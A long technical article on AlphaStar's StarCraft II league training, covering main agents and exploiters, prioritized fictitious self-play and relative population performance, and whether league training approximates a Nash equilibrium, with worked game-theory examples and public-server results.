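The main agents don't have to respond until this point. The next table follows one of them, assuming that it beats each of the league's 300 other players 95% of the time and that 40 of those players are frozen main exploiters. The table uses $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p=2$. For the 15% of games reserved for old threats, it uses DI-engine's rule, which gives these games to main exploiters if the agent beats any of them less than 30% of the time.

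| Stage | Main agent's win rate against the exploiter | Exploiter's share of the main agent's games |
|---|---|---|
| Newly frozen | 25% | 34% |
| Defence half learned | 50% | 12.5% |
| Defence mostly learned | 75% | 4% |
| Defence learned | 95% | 0.2% |
| Defence partly forgotten | 60% | 9% |
| Defence forgotten | 25% | 34% |

At first, one opponent out of 301 accounts for a third of the main agent's games. About 21 percentage points come from the half of the schedule that covers the whole league, and about 13 come from the reserved 15%. DI-engine's 30% limit matches the freezing rule's 70% threshold, because the main agent wins less than 30% of its games against an exploiter that beats it more than 70% of the time. Any main exploiter that entered the league by winning therefore qualifies for the reserved games immediately.

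The main agent now loses often enough for the cause to matter, and the frozen exploiter can't adjust to whatever it learns. It might learn to build one detector in time, or to send a scout to look for the building that produces Dark Templars. It can't put all its resources into detectors, because its opponents in the other two thirds of its games would take advantage of that, so training keeps only defences that barely weaken it against the rest of the league.

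Once the main agent beats the exploiter 95% of the time, newer threats take the exploiter's place in the schedule. The main agent's defence may not be complete, because it has learned to beat one frozen player that attacks at certain times and hides its buildings in certain places. A variation on that strategy might still beat it. But new main exploiters keep starting from the supervised agent, and if a variation works well against the current main agents, a new exploiter may find it.

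The frozen exploiter stays in the league permanently. If the main agent later stops building detectors to save resources, its win rate against the old exploiter falls, and it is scheduled to play that exploiter again. Ordinary PFSP games deal with mild forgetting, and the reserved 15% of games add more practice if the win rate falls below 30%. The reserved games do not cover strategies found by league exploiters, so those strategies return only through ordinary games.

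DeepMind saw strategies rise and fall like this in the first AlphaStar league, which it described in January 2019. Each agent in that league had its own objective, such as beating one particular opponent, but the two fixed kinds of exploiter did not exist yet. Early on, the agents favoured risky rushes with Dark Templars or with Photon Cannons, which are defensive buildings that a player can build next to the enemy's base. As training went on, they gave these up. Later strategies included building more workers than usual for a stronger economy, and sacrificing two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. DeepMind compares this to how human players have discovered new strategies over the years that beat the previously popular ones.

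### Twelve learners for three competitors

The full league trained twelve agents at the same time: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks. Half of these chips updated the agent's network, and the other half chose its actions in 16,000 simultaneous games. By Han and colleagues' count, the whole league ran 192,000 games at once and also needed 50,400 ordinary processor cores, mainly to run StarCraft.

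Training AlphaStar's league took about 17,000 TPU-days in total. Exploiters used three quarters of that, so the full league needed four times as much computation as the three main agents alone. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent greatly increases the computation needed for training. Every agent in AlphaStar's league had the same hardware, whereas Han and colleagues, who used less computation overall, gave their main agent 32 graphics processors and each exploiter eight.

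Exploiters also made up most of the league's almost 900 players. Vinyals and colleagues mention that the main agents' player number 40 appeared on day 20, which suggests that each main agent added about two copies a day. At that rate, the three main agents would have added roughly 260 players over 44 days, leaving more than 600 frozen exploiters. The pool of past players from which main agents drew opponents therefore contained more than twice as many exploiters as old main agents.

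Nine of the twelve learners trained exploiters, which DeepMind never entered against people. Only the main agents played on the public server, each as a single network running on one high-end consumer graphics card. For the December 2018 matches against professionals, DeepMind had drawn several agents from the first league's equilibrium mixture, so the human players faced a changing set of opponents. In the final version, each main agent had to counter every strategy on its own, and the exploiters could help it only during training.

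## Did the exploiters make the main agents harder to exploit?

Exploiters used three quarters of the league's computing power. To test directly whether they made the main agents harder to exploit, one could freeze one main agent trained with exploiters and one trained without them, train a new opponent against each with equal resources, and compare the opponents' win rates. Vinyals and colleagues report no such test. They did train new opponents against fixed players, but those players were ten early league exploiters, and the purpose was to compare learning rules. Their evidence on exploitability comes from a small experiment with and without exploiters and from several observations of the full league, which they could not compare with an exploiter-free version.

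### Leagues with and without exploiters

The experiment used the same reduced, Protoss-only setting as the comparison of self-play with PFSP, and main agents split their games evenly between the two. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a league of main agents alone, then one that also had main exploiters, and then one with both kinds of exploiter. They rated the main agents against the separate test opponents and also computed the relative population performance (RPP) of each whole league, which compares it with another population:

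| League | Elo of the main agents | RPP of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The Elo column is more useful here because it measures the main agents themselves. They gained 284 points in total, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67% or 76% against a main agent trained without exploiters, depending on which of the paper's two approximately equivalent formulas one uses. Mixing PFSP into self-play had raised Elo by only 21 points. The main agents became stronger on average, even though preparing for specialists could have made them too cautious to win ordinary games.

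The choice of test opponents may have favoured the third league, though. They were the 17 validation agents and 40 early players from the full league, at least 20 of which were league exploiters. Main agents that had trained with league exploiters had already met opponents of that kind, if not those particular ones. Elo also combines results against all 57 opponents into one number, so an agent could have a high rating and still have a serious weakness against one of them.

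It's also hard to tell how much of the gain came from the exploiters' special role. Adding exploiters adds learners, and the paper does not specify whether the limit of $10^{10}$ steps applied to each learner or to the whole league. If it applied to each learner, the leagues with exploiters used more computation in total. More opponents of any kind might also have improved the main agents, and the paper does not test this with a league that has extra main agents in place of the exploiters. It also does not test a league with league exploiters but no main exploiters, so the last 131 points may depend on having both. The paper gives one result per league and does not mention repeating the training runs.

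### How relative population performance works

RPP comes from Balduzzi and colleagues, who wanted a way to compare groups of agents in games where no single agent is best. It treats the choice of a player as a game in its own right. One side picks a player from league A, the other picks one from league B, and the two players then meet. Let $P_{ij}$ be the win rate of A's player $i$ against B's player $j$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the equilibrium mixtures for the two sides. Then

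$$\text{RPP}(A,B) = p^{\top} P\, q = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, P_{ij}\, q_j .$$

This is the value of the game in which each league chooses a player, so it is the same whichever equilibrium is used. On the win-rate scale Vinyals and colleagues use, 50% means the two leagues are equally strong.

Suppose each league has two players, and A's players have these win rates:

| | against B1 | against B2 |
|---|---|---|
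| A1 | 90% | 40% |
| A2 | 30% | 80% |

If A always sends A1, B replies with B2 and holds A to a 40% win rate. If A always sends A2, B replies with B1 and holds it to 30%. If A sends each player half the time, it wins $0.5 \times 90\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 60\%$ against B1 and $0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 60\%$ against B2, so B's choice makes no difference. B can hold A to 60% by sending B1 in 40% of games and B2 in the rest. The RPP of A against B is therefore 60%, and that of B against A is 40%.

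Now suppose B trains a new player, B3, against which A1 wins only 20% of games and A2 only 30%. B should always send B3, A should always send A2, and A's RPP falls to 30%. A's players haven't changed. They already had this weakness when the RPP was 60%, but no player in league B could exploit it.

Vinyals and colleagues write in a caption that RPP measures exploitability. As the example shows, it only measures exploitability by the players in the other league. They are more careful in the Methods section, where they describe a league with high RPP as one that can exploit the other league without being too exploitable by it.

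RPP also describes the whole league, including its exploiters. If A in the original table gains an exploiter that beats both B1 and B2 in 70% of games, A's RPP rises from 60% to 70%, although A1 and A2 have not improved. More generally, Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding members to a population can never lower its performance against another population. The leagues with exploiters therefore had an advantage in the RPP column whether or not their main agents had improved. That advantage could have been large, because the league without exploiters probably contained only about five players.

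An RPP figure compares one population with another, and the paper does not name the second population behind 6%, 35% and 62%. The numbers can't be each league's average result against the other two. Any two leagues' RPPs against each other add up to 100%, so the three averages would add up to 150%, but the reported figures add up to 103%. The researchers may have used a fixed reference population, such as players from the full league. Without knowing how strong it was, readers can't judge whether 62% is impressive, though the order of the three leagues would still be informative.

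Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, compared a league of their own design with their re-implementation of AlphaStar's league, each after ten days of training. Their league had an RPP of 78%, and the re-implemented one had 22%. Across all the players in both leagues, the re-implemented AlphaStar main agent won 70% of its games on average, but only 1% against the opponent it did worst against. It had much less training than DeepMind's agents, so the 1% is weak evidence about them, but it shows how much worse a main agent's worst result can be than its average or its league's RPP.

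One way to fix RPP is to replace the second league with every strategy the game allows. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) proposes such a measure, population exploitability, which is zero when some mixture of the population's strategies is an equilibrium. The paper also proves that giving a population a wider range of results against its opponents is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering its exploitability. An agent could widen that range just by losing in a new way. AlphaStar's exploiters were rewarded for winning, so they had no reason to do that, but a more varied league still isn't automatically less exploitable. Nobody can compute population exploitability for StarCraft, because that requires finding a best response among all possible strategies.

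### Why did the main exploiters' ratings fall?

Vinyals and colleagues rated all the frozen players in the full league on one Elo scale, using a tournament between them. Over the 44 days of training, the main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races, while the main exploiters' ratings fell. The researchers interpret this decline as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust.

This explanation makes sense if other players in the league shared the main agents' early weaknesses. Early in training, many players might lose to the same simple rush. A main exploiter that discovered the rush would beat the main agents and many others, so it would get a high rating. Once the main agents had learned to stop such attacks, a new exploiter would have to rely on a narrower trick that may work only against them, so its rating would be lower.

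But the exploiters may have become weaker. As the main agents improve, each new exploiter has to spend more of its limited training time catching up with them. A late exploiter could therefore miss a weakness that it would have found with more training. Huang and colleagues saw the exploiters in their re-implementation gradually lose their ability to beat the main agent, and they suspect that exploring the whole space of strategies had become too hard for the exploiters.

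We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, because they come from games against the entire league, whereas a main exploiter trains only against main agents. For example, one late exploiter could beat the current main agents in 75% of games but win only 30% against the league, while another could win 10% against the main agents and 45% against the league. The second would have the higher rating, even though only the first had found a weakness in the main agents.

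Better evidence would be how often each main exploiter beat the main agents of its own time, or how many exploiters reached the 70% threshold before the timeout. Each exploiter was a newly trained opponent for those agents, so its results were close to a direct test of exploitability, repeated throughout training. The paper doesn't report these figures, and shows the win rates between players only as a colour-coded grid. A falling success rate could mean either that the main agents had become robust or that the exploiters needed more training to find a weakness. Giving a few late exploiters several times as many steps would help distinguish the two. If they still failed, that would be good evidence that the main agents had become robust.

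### Strategies kept out of the league

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 validation agents that never joined the league. For each validation agent, they picked an interesting human strategy, such as a rush with Photon Cannons or an early switch to flying units, and fixed the strategy statistic $z$ to it during training. The validation agents trained in a league of main agents, with no exploiters.

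A main agent played 160 games against each of the 17 validation agents, and the researchers tracked how many match-ups ended with more than 80 wins. The paper is inconsistent about whose wins were counted. The caption defines the measure as the proportion of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 games, and adds that its steady increase shows robustness. Taken literally, this would mean that the main agents were losing to more and more strategies. But the graph's axis is labelled "Validation strategies beaten (%)", which fits both the claim of robustness and the main text, where the main agents perform better over time. The caption almost certainly has the two sides reversed.

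With 160 games, luck plays a fairly small part. A main agent that would win 45% of games in the long run has about a 9% chance of passing the threshold anyway. The bigger limitation is that the measure ignores the margin of victory, as three invented agents show:

| Agent | Wins out of 160 against each validation agent | Strategies beaten | Worst win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 82 against all 17 | 100% | 51% |
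| E | 152 against 16 of them, 16 against the other | 94% | 10% |
| F | 78 against all 17 | 0% | 49% |

D and F play almost equally well but get opposite scores. E looks nearly perfect, but an opponent who knew its one weakness would beat it 90% of the time.

The test shows that the main agents weren't just memorizing how to beat particular frozen players, since they had never trained against these 17 validation agents. The strategies were probably less new to them. Main agents received extra reward for following strategies from human games, so some may well have used Photon Cannon rushes against one another during training. The validation agents also stayed fixed, and nobody trained them to exploit weaknesses in the final main agents. Doing better against them is evidence of robustness to a range of known human strategies, but not to an opponent that adapts.

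It is also unclear whether the exploiters caused the improvement. The main agents trained for 44 days and became stronger in general, so they might have beaten more of the validation agents even in a league without exploiters. The small experiment provides some evidence that exploiters helped, because its test opponents included the same 17 agents and its main agents did better when they trained with exploiters. But the Elo ratings combine results against those agents with results against the 40 league players, and the paper does not list the two separately.

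### The equilibrium mixture over time

If training cycles through the same strategies, old ones should keep becoming useful again. To check for this, Vinyals and colleagues computed an equilibrium mixture of the league's players at successive points in training. As in the RPP example, each side chooses which players to use, but here both sides choose from the same league. By definition, the mixture at least breaks even against every player in the league.

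At each point in AlphaStar's training, the mixture put most of its weight on recent players and little on earlier ones. This is much closer to a league where each new player beats all earlier ones, which would give the newest player all the weight, than to one that had produced rock, paper and scissors in turn, which would give each a third and leave two thirds with the older players. Player 40, for example, entered the mixture when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players completely dominated it. By then the main agent it was copied from had probably added about ten more copies.

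This is good evidence that the league did not forget much. If the calculation covered the whole league, as the main text states, recent players could together match every exploiter found so far. But the graph's axis is labelled "Main agent ID", so it's unclear how the graph would show any weight on exploiters.

This does not establish low exploitability, for two reasons. First, the guarantee applies to the mixture, not its individual members, and DeepMind entered its final main agents on the public server one at a time. Second, the mixture depends on which players the league contains. If a league has discovered only rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, and rock looks obsolete. Once someone adds scissors, rock is needed again. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in any finite population, an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed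 yet.

### Cycles in the league's results

Vinyals and colleagues analysed the league using a tournament of around 130 million games, or about 320 for each pair of players if they were spread evenly. The resulting table of win rates, called the payoff matrix, contains roughly 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter and about 200 involving only main agents.

Part of that difference is simply due to numbers, because most of the possible groups of three players include an exploiter. Assuming 900 players in total, of which main agents contributed about 260, the comparison looks like this:

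| Group of three | Possible groups | Cycles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exploiter | 118 million | 3,000,000 | 2.5% |
| Main agents only | 2.9 million | 200 | 0.007% |

Cycles were still more than 300 times as common in groups with an exploiter. For comparison, if a single coin flip decided which player in each pair was better, a quarter of all groups would form a cycle.

The count's 70% win-rate threshold makes cycles among main agents even rarer. Two consecutive copies of a main agent are about equally strong, so neither beats the other 70% of the time, and no cycle can include both. The count also excludes cycles in which each player beats the next 65% of the time. Even so, the rarity of strong cycles is consistent with the other signs that the main agents kept improving without forgetting.

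Other researchers have since analysed the same matrix and found a mostly transitive league. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) represents various games as networks showing which strategies do better against which. The features of the AlphaStar league's network were close to those of games based on Elo ratings and far from those of rock-paper-scissors. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) breaks the matrix into small two-by-two games. In most of these, one option is better whatever the other side does. Cyclic games are most common among players from the middle of training. These studies confirm the pattern with different methods, but they aren't independent evidence because they all use results from the same training run.

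The pattern may also reflect how the league worked more than how good its players were. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) warn that the matrix shows the structure of AlphaStar's league and not necessarily that of StarCraft. Later players trained to beat earlier ones, which were frozen and could not respond, so the first players look almost as if they were designed to lose. This kind of training tends to produce a neat order in which newer players beat older ones. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, cycles start to appear as exploiters join the league.

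The main agents can improve steadily and still all share a weakness. For example, each new version might fight better than the last, but none of them might build detectors. Every version would beat the earlier ones without cycles, and the equilibrium mixture would always favour the newest, yet a Dark Templar rush could still beat them all. If an exploiter in the league had found that rush, the matrix would show it, and the main agents would have had a chance to learn from it. Otherwise, none of the league's internal measurements would reveal the weakness.

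## Does league training approximate an equilibrium?

Several methods that resemble league training provably reach a Nash equilibrium. AlphaStar's league borrows from these methods but differs from each of them, and no one has proved that it also reaches an equilibrium. Such a proof could rule out weaknesses that the league's own measurements can't reveal. Training does push a main agent towards a strategy that is safe against the league's own players, but how close that strategy comes to an equilibrium of StarCraft depends on which strategies the league contains.

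### The double oracle method

The full payoff table of a large game is too big to write down, but an equilibrium may need only a few of its rows and columns. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, looks for those few. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response, and each player has one:

1. Start with a small set of known strategies for each player, perhaps just one.
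2. Compute an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only known strategies.
3. For each player, find a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, searching all the strategies that the full game allows.
4. If neither response improves on the current mixtures, stop. Otherwise, add the responses to the known strategies and go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, this takes three rounds:

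| Round | Known moves | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | +1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | +1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any move | 0 |

The method had to add every move because the only equilibrium uses all three.

The method eventually stops because a finite game has finitely many pure strategies, and each round adds at least one new strategy until then. It stops when neither player has a better response anywhere in the full game, which means the current mixtures are an equilibrium. *CAP-DO* (2026), a paper on solving families of related games, shows that the number of additions is at most the number of strategies missing from the starting sets. The proof that the method reaches an equilibrium assumes exact solutions of the restricted games, exact best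 responses and unlimited time.

That limit is too large to be useful in practice, since even noughts and crosses has more than $10^{567}$ pure strategies that behave differently, according to Czarnecki and colleagues. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, write that the method typically needs only tens or hundreds of rounds to reach strong play, even in very large games. But they also constructed games in which it takes exponentially long.

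In one of these, both players secretly choose a number. The larger number scores 1 point, or 2 points if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the largest number allowed. But the best response to any smaller number is the next number up, so the method climbs by only one number per round. If the players spell out their numbers in 20 binary digits, there are about a million numbers, and the method needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach the largest from a random start.

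However many rounds a league trained on this game, an opponent who chose the next number up would score 2 points against its newest player. The league's own match results would not show this weakness, because each new player would beat all the earlier ones.

### Learned best responses

Nobody can compute an exact best response in StarCraft. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the double oracle method to such games. Their framework, Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO), approximates the best response by training a neural network with reinforcement learning. In each round, it freezes the existing players and trains the new network against opponents drawn from a mixture of them. The network then joins the pool, and PSRO plays the missing match-ups to estimate their payoffs before computing the next mixture.

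PSRO leaves the rule for that mixture open, and several familiar methods correspond to different choices:

| Opponents of the new player | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Only the newest player | Iterated best response, a simple form of self-play |
| All existing players equally | Fictitious self-play |
| The equilibrium mixture of existing players | Double oracle |
| A mixture near equilibrium, with a minimum share for every player | The compromise that Lanctot and colleagues proposed |

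Lanctot and colleagues wanted a compromise because a network trained only against the equilibrium mixture may not learn to play against opponents outside it.

With the equilibrium mixture, PSRO keeps a version of the double oracle guarantee. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues explain in their 2024 survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that PSRO then reaches an equilibrium of a finite game given enough rounds, as long as training always has some chance of finding a profitable response when one exists.

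Leslie and Collins proved in 2006 that fictitious play still converges in two-player zero-sum games when the best responses are approximate, as learned ones are, if their errors shrink to zero. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) builds on this result and gives each player two learners. One uses reinforcement learning to approximate a best response to the opponent's average strategy. The other learns to imitate the player's own average behaviour over all rounds, because the convergence guarantee applies to that average.

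Researchers differ in how closely they link AlphaStar to these methods. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length survey, treats league training as one version of a general algorithm that alternates between adding a best response and updating the opponent mixture. Zhang and Sandholm count StarCraft among the successes of the double oracle method with learned responses. Vinyals and colleagues say only that PSRO is "related to League training", which sets its own targets for the best responses. Their description is more accurate because league training differs from these methods in ways that affect every part of the proofs.

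### What the league changes

The double oracle method gets its opponent mixture by solving a payoff table, whereas a main agent's PFSP weights come from its own current win rates. In principle, PFSP could still lead to an equilibrium. If the league contained every pure strategy in the game, an agent that maximized its worst result against any of them would be playing an equilibrium strategy. But PFSP only approximates this max–min goal, and the approximation depends on how many players use each strategy.

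For example, suppose a league contains ten players who always throw rock, one who always throws paper and one who always throws scissors. The table shows where different training objectives would lead an agent that can mix its moves freely, counting a draw as half a win:

| Objective | Rock / paper / scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best average result (FSP) | 0% / 100% / 0% | 1 |
| PFSP, $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p=2$ | 33.3% / 62.9% / 3.8% | 0.30 |
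| PFSP, $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $p=4$ | 33.3% / 50.4% / 16.3% | 0.17 |
| Best worst-case result (max–min) | One third each | 0 |

The nine extra rock players do not change the max–min solution, but they shift PFSP towards paper. If AlphaStar's exploiters kept rediscovering one attack, the main agents would have prepared more for that attack and less for rarer ones.

In the double oracle method, training can stop when the search for a better response fails, because that failure proves the current mixtures are an equilibrium. The league loses this test by using PFSP, because a main agent that stops improving against its PFSP opponents may only have found the best compromise for the current league.

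The time limit on exploiters weakens the guarantee further. PSRO can still converge with approximate responses, because its condition requires only some chance of success in each round. But convergence may take a great many rounds, and the league had few. If every main exploiter ran until its timeout, each race's made about 48 attempts in 44 days. An exploit that each attempt had a 1% chance of finding would then have had a 62% chance of going undiscovered.

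AlphaStar's agents also learn at the same time. In PSRO, the opponents don't change while a new player trains, so that player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. A main agent in AlphaStar plays at least 35% of its games against current main agents, which are also learning, and main exploiters train against changing opponents too. Standard convergence results for a single learner don't apply, and the agent may never settle on a best response. League exploiters are less affected because they play only frozen copies.

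There were good practical reasons to train the players in parallel. Lanctot and colleagues noted that players may have to relearn basic skills in every round of PSRO, so they also built a parallel version, in which a fixed number of players train at once against slightly outdated copies of each other. This version scales better but is somewhat less accurate. Training AlphaStar's almost 900 players one after another, at eleven hours each, would have taken more than a year.

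### One network in place of a mixture

The guarantees for the double oracle method and fictitious play apply to a mixture or an average of strategies. The first version of AlphaStar came fairly close to playing such a mixture. For the December 2018 matches, DeepMind drew agents without replacement from the league's equilibrium mixture, which it called the "least exploitable set of complementary competitors".

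Strictly speaking, that differs from playing the mixture. Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors uses each move once over three games, in random order. An opponent who knows this can expect to gain nothing in the first game, half a point in the second and a full point in the third, when only one move is left. The professionals had never seen AlphaStar's agents before, so they could hardly have exploited this.

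In the final version, a single network played all the games for its race. It could still vary its strategy, because the program chose actions at random using probabilities the network assigned. Suppose the ideal mixture is to rush in 50% of games, build air units in 30% and prepare a late army in 20%. A single network can rush with a probability of 50%. When it doesn't rush, it can choose air units 60% of the time (30% of all games) and otherwise prepare a late army.

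The network then has to remember which plan it chose. AlphaStar's network can do this in principle because its input includes all its earlier actions. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that random choices made step by step can reproduce any mixture of complete plans if the player remembers everything it has seen and done. On the public server, AlphaStar played without a strategy statistic $z$, so its variety had to come from the network's random choices.

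Training may not teach an agent to play each strategy with the right probability. Against any fixed mixture of opponents, at least one pure strategy is a best response, so an agent gains nothing from being unpredictable. PFSP changes this by adjusting the mixture according to the agent's results. If a main agent always rushed, it would face players that beat rushes more often until it varied its play. The penalty for drifting from the supervised agent also preserves some randomness, since that agent learned from many people. But AlphaStar has no learner that imitates a main agent's average behaviour over time, as in the method of Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver. Fictitious play's guarantee applies to that average, so it does not carry over to the final network.

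Recent theory suggests that a good final strategy is harder to reach than a good average strategy. *The Harder Path* (2026) studies players who learn only from the results of their own moves. On one of its measures, halving the exploitability of the final strategies takes about 16 times as many rounds in the worst case, even with the best possible algorithm, while four times as many are enough for the average strategies.

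Training can approach an equilibrium without a population of agents. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that an ordinary policy-gradient method can do this in two-player zero-sum games if it includes a suitable regularization penalty. The training time grows polynomially with the number of game states, but StarCraft has far too many states for the guarantee to be useful. AlphaStar's penalty for drifting from the supervised agent is also a kind of regularization, but it pulls the agent towards human play, which isn't necessarily close to an equilibrium.

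### Safe inside the league, exploitable outside it

Even an exact equilibrium of the league may be exploitable in the full game. Suppose a league has discovered rock, paper and scissors, and plays each a third of the time. No player in the league can gain against this mixture, and further games among them would not reveal any outside strategy that beats it.

Some people play the game with a fourth move, the well. Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose, while paper covers it and wins. Against the league's mixture, the well therefore scores an average of $(1+1-1)/3 = 1/3$ of a point per game. The table compares that mixture with the equilibrium of the four-move game:

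| Opponent's move | Score against rock, paper and scissors, one third each | Score against paper, scissors and well, one third each |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1/3 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 0 |
| Well | +1/3 | 0 |

Optimal play in rock-paper-scissors uses rock a third of the time. When well is added as a fourth move, optimal play never uses rock, because well scores at least as much as rock against every move.

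An exploiter that never tries the well would score zero against the league's original mixture, although the mixture's true exploitability is 1/3. A failed search for an exploit therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and the true value could be zero or much higher. Bighashdel and colleagues mention the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for strategies that survive such a search, and interpret it as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE".

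In StarCraft, even the lower bound is uncertain when the two sides play different races, because nobody knows the value of those match-ups. If a Zerg opponent beat AlphaStar's Protoss agent in 55% of games, the extra 5 points might reflect an advantage for Zerg rather than a flaw in the agent.

Ignoring undiscovered strategies can also make training very slow. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied rules that choose the opponent mixture using only results between known players. They proved that for every such rule there is a game in which PSRO, even with exact best responses, either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. With 100 strategies, such a rule could take 99 rounds in a game where a rule based on knowledge of the full game would need at most three.

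The theorem does not strictly apply to PFSP, whose weights change while the learner trains, but PFSP also uses only results against existing players. The theorem also does not show that StarCraft is a bad case, because each game in the proof is built specifically to defeat the rule. Zhang and colleagues propose a different way to expand the population. Each round, their method trains several candidates and adds the one it estimates would leave the population least exploitable. It makes this estimate by training new opponents against the population with each candidate included. AlphaStar's exploiters also search outside the existing population, but the league freezes them without checking whether adding them makes the league less exploitable.

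Other new guarantees cover only the strategies that training has found. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) cites AlphaStar as a case where both the restricted game's solution and the best responses are approximate. It treats such training as one continuous learning process. A new strategy enters the mixture with the weight it would have earned if it had been available from the start, calculated from its score against the opponent's average play so far. For example, if two existing strategies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one has a weight of 3, the new one gets half of the play and the other two keep their two-to-one ratio. An earlier method would have reset each strategy's share to a third.

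Wang and colleagues proved that after $T$ rounds with a final population of $k$ strategies, the exploitability of the average play is at most a constant times $\sqrt{k/T}$. The proof assumes that payoffs are exact and that new strategies don't disrupt the mixture too much. Four times as many strategies would need four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. But the bound covers only exploitability by strategies already in the population, so it excludes a strategy like the well until training discovers it.

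### How large and how varied must a population be?

A larger population leaves fewer strategies undiscovered, but not every new player helps. Balduzzi and colleagues define a population's effective diversity as

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(A_{ij}, 0),$$

where $p$ is the population's equilibrium mixture and $A_{ij}$ is player $i$'s average score against player $j$. It measures how strongly the members of the equilibrium mixture beat one another. For rock, paper and scissors, it is 1/3, because there are three winning pairs, each with a weight of 1/9. A second scissors player would not change this, and neither would a player who loses to everyone in an original way. If one player beats all the others, the effective diversity is zero.

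Balduzzi and colleagues also found that working on weaknesses can make a population less diverse. If a rock player trains against paper, which beats it, its play moves towards scissors. If the paper and scissors players also train against whatever beats them, all three move towards an even mix of the moves and become more alike. That mix is right for a main agent, but a league made up only of such agents would cover less of the game. AlphaStar's exploiters keep adding specialists to the league.

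Czarnecki and colleagues compare games to a spinning top to explain how many players are needed. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to almost everyone, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play.

In an idealized version, the strategies form layers. Each strategy beats everything in the layers below, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training repeatedly adds a player that beats everyone in the population and removes an existing one. If a layer consists of rock, paper and scissors, a population with room for only one player can cycle through them forever. If the population holds all three, no strategy in that layer beats them all, so the next player has to come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that training always reaches the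 top layer if the population is at least as large as the widest layer it has to pass through. Starting above the widest part reduces the number of players needed, which is another possible benefit of beginning with human replays, as AlphaStar did.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" tested the effect of population size using about 1,000 programs for each of several small games, including Connect Four and noughts and crosses. Small populations cycled among programs, but above a critical size, training almost always reached the strongest one. In an artificial, purely cyclic game, no population size stopped the cycling.

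Real games don't have such neat layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also proved a result for a looser grouping. The first group contains the strategies in the game's equilibrium mixture. Removing them and solving the remaining game gives the second group, and so on. If a population includes an entire group, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a stronger group. AlphaStar freezes a league exploiter early if its win rate is above 70% against every player, which tests for such a strategy. But the timeout also adds players that don't meet this condition, and nobody knows whether the league ever contained an entire group.

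A league cannot cover all the strategies at the skill level where StarCraft strategies are most varied. Czarnecki and colleagues calculated that ten-minute games allow cycles of at least $2^{36{,}000}$ strategies. In their construction, two players meet and signal code numbers through tiny movements, 60 a second, then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. Nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so a league can safely ignore these strategies. It would only need to cover the strong ones, and there may be few enough of them if strategies become less varied as skill increases.

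There is no good evidence that league training approximates an equilibrium. Czarnecki and colleagues include StarCraft II among the games with the spinning-top shape, but their data for it come from AlphaStar's payoff matrix, which partly reflects how the league trained its players. They also note that the width of the widest layer has no simple method of calculation short of searching the entire game. Nobody could therefore have calculated in advance whether 900 players would be enough for StarCraft.

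## Which strategies did the league fail to cover?

A weakness shared by every league player would not show up in the league's own results, but it could show up in games against people, who use strategies that no league player does. Several versions of AlphaStar played against people in 2018 and 2019 and won most of the games. Their losses suggest that training had prepared them poorly for some situations, especially long games against unusual or changing armies.

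### Ninety games on the public server

AlphaStar's three final main agents each played 30 games on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service. Vinyals and colleagues break down their wins by the opponent's race:

| AlphaStar's race | All games | vs. Protoss | vs. Terran | vs. Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
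| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

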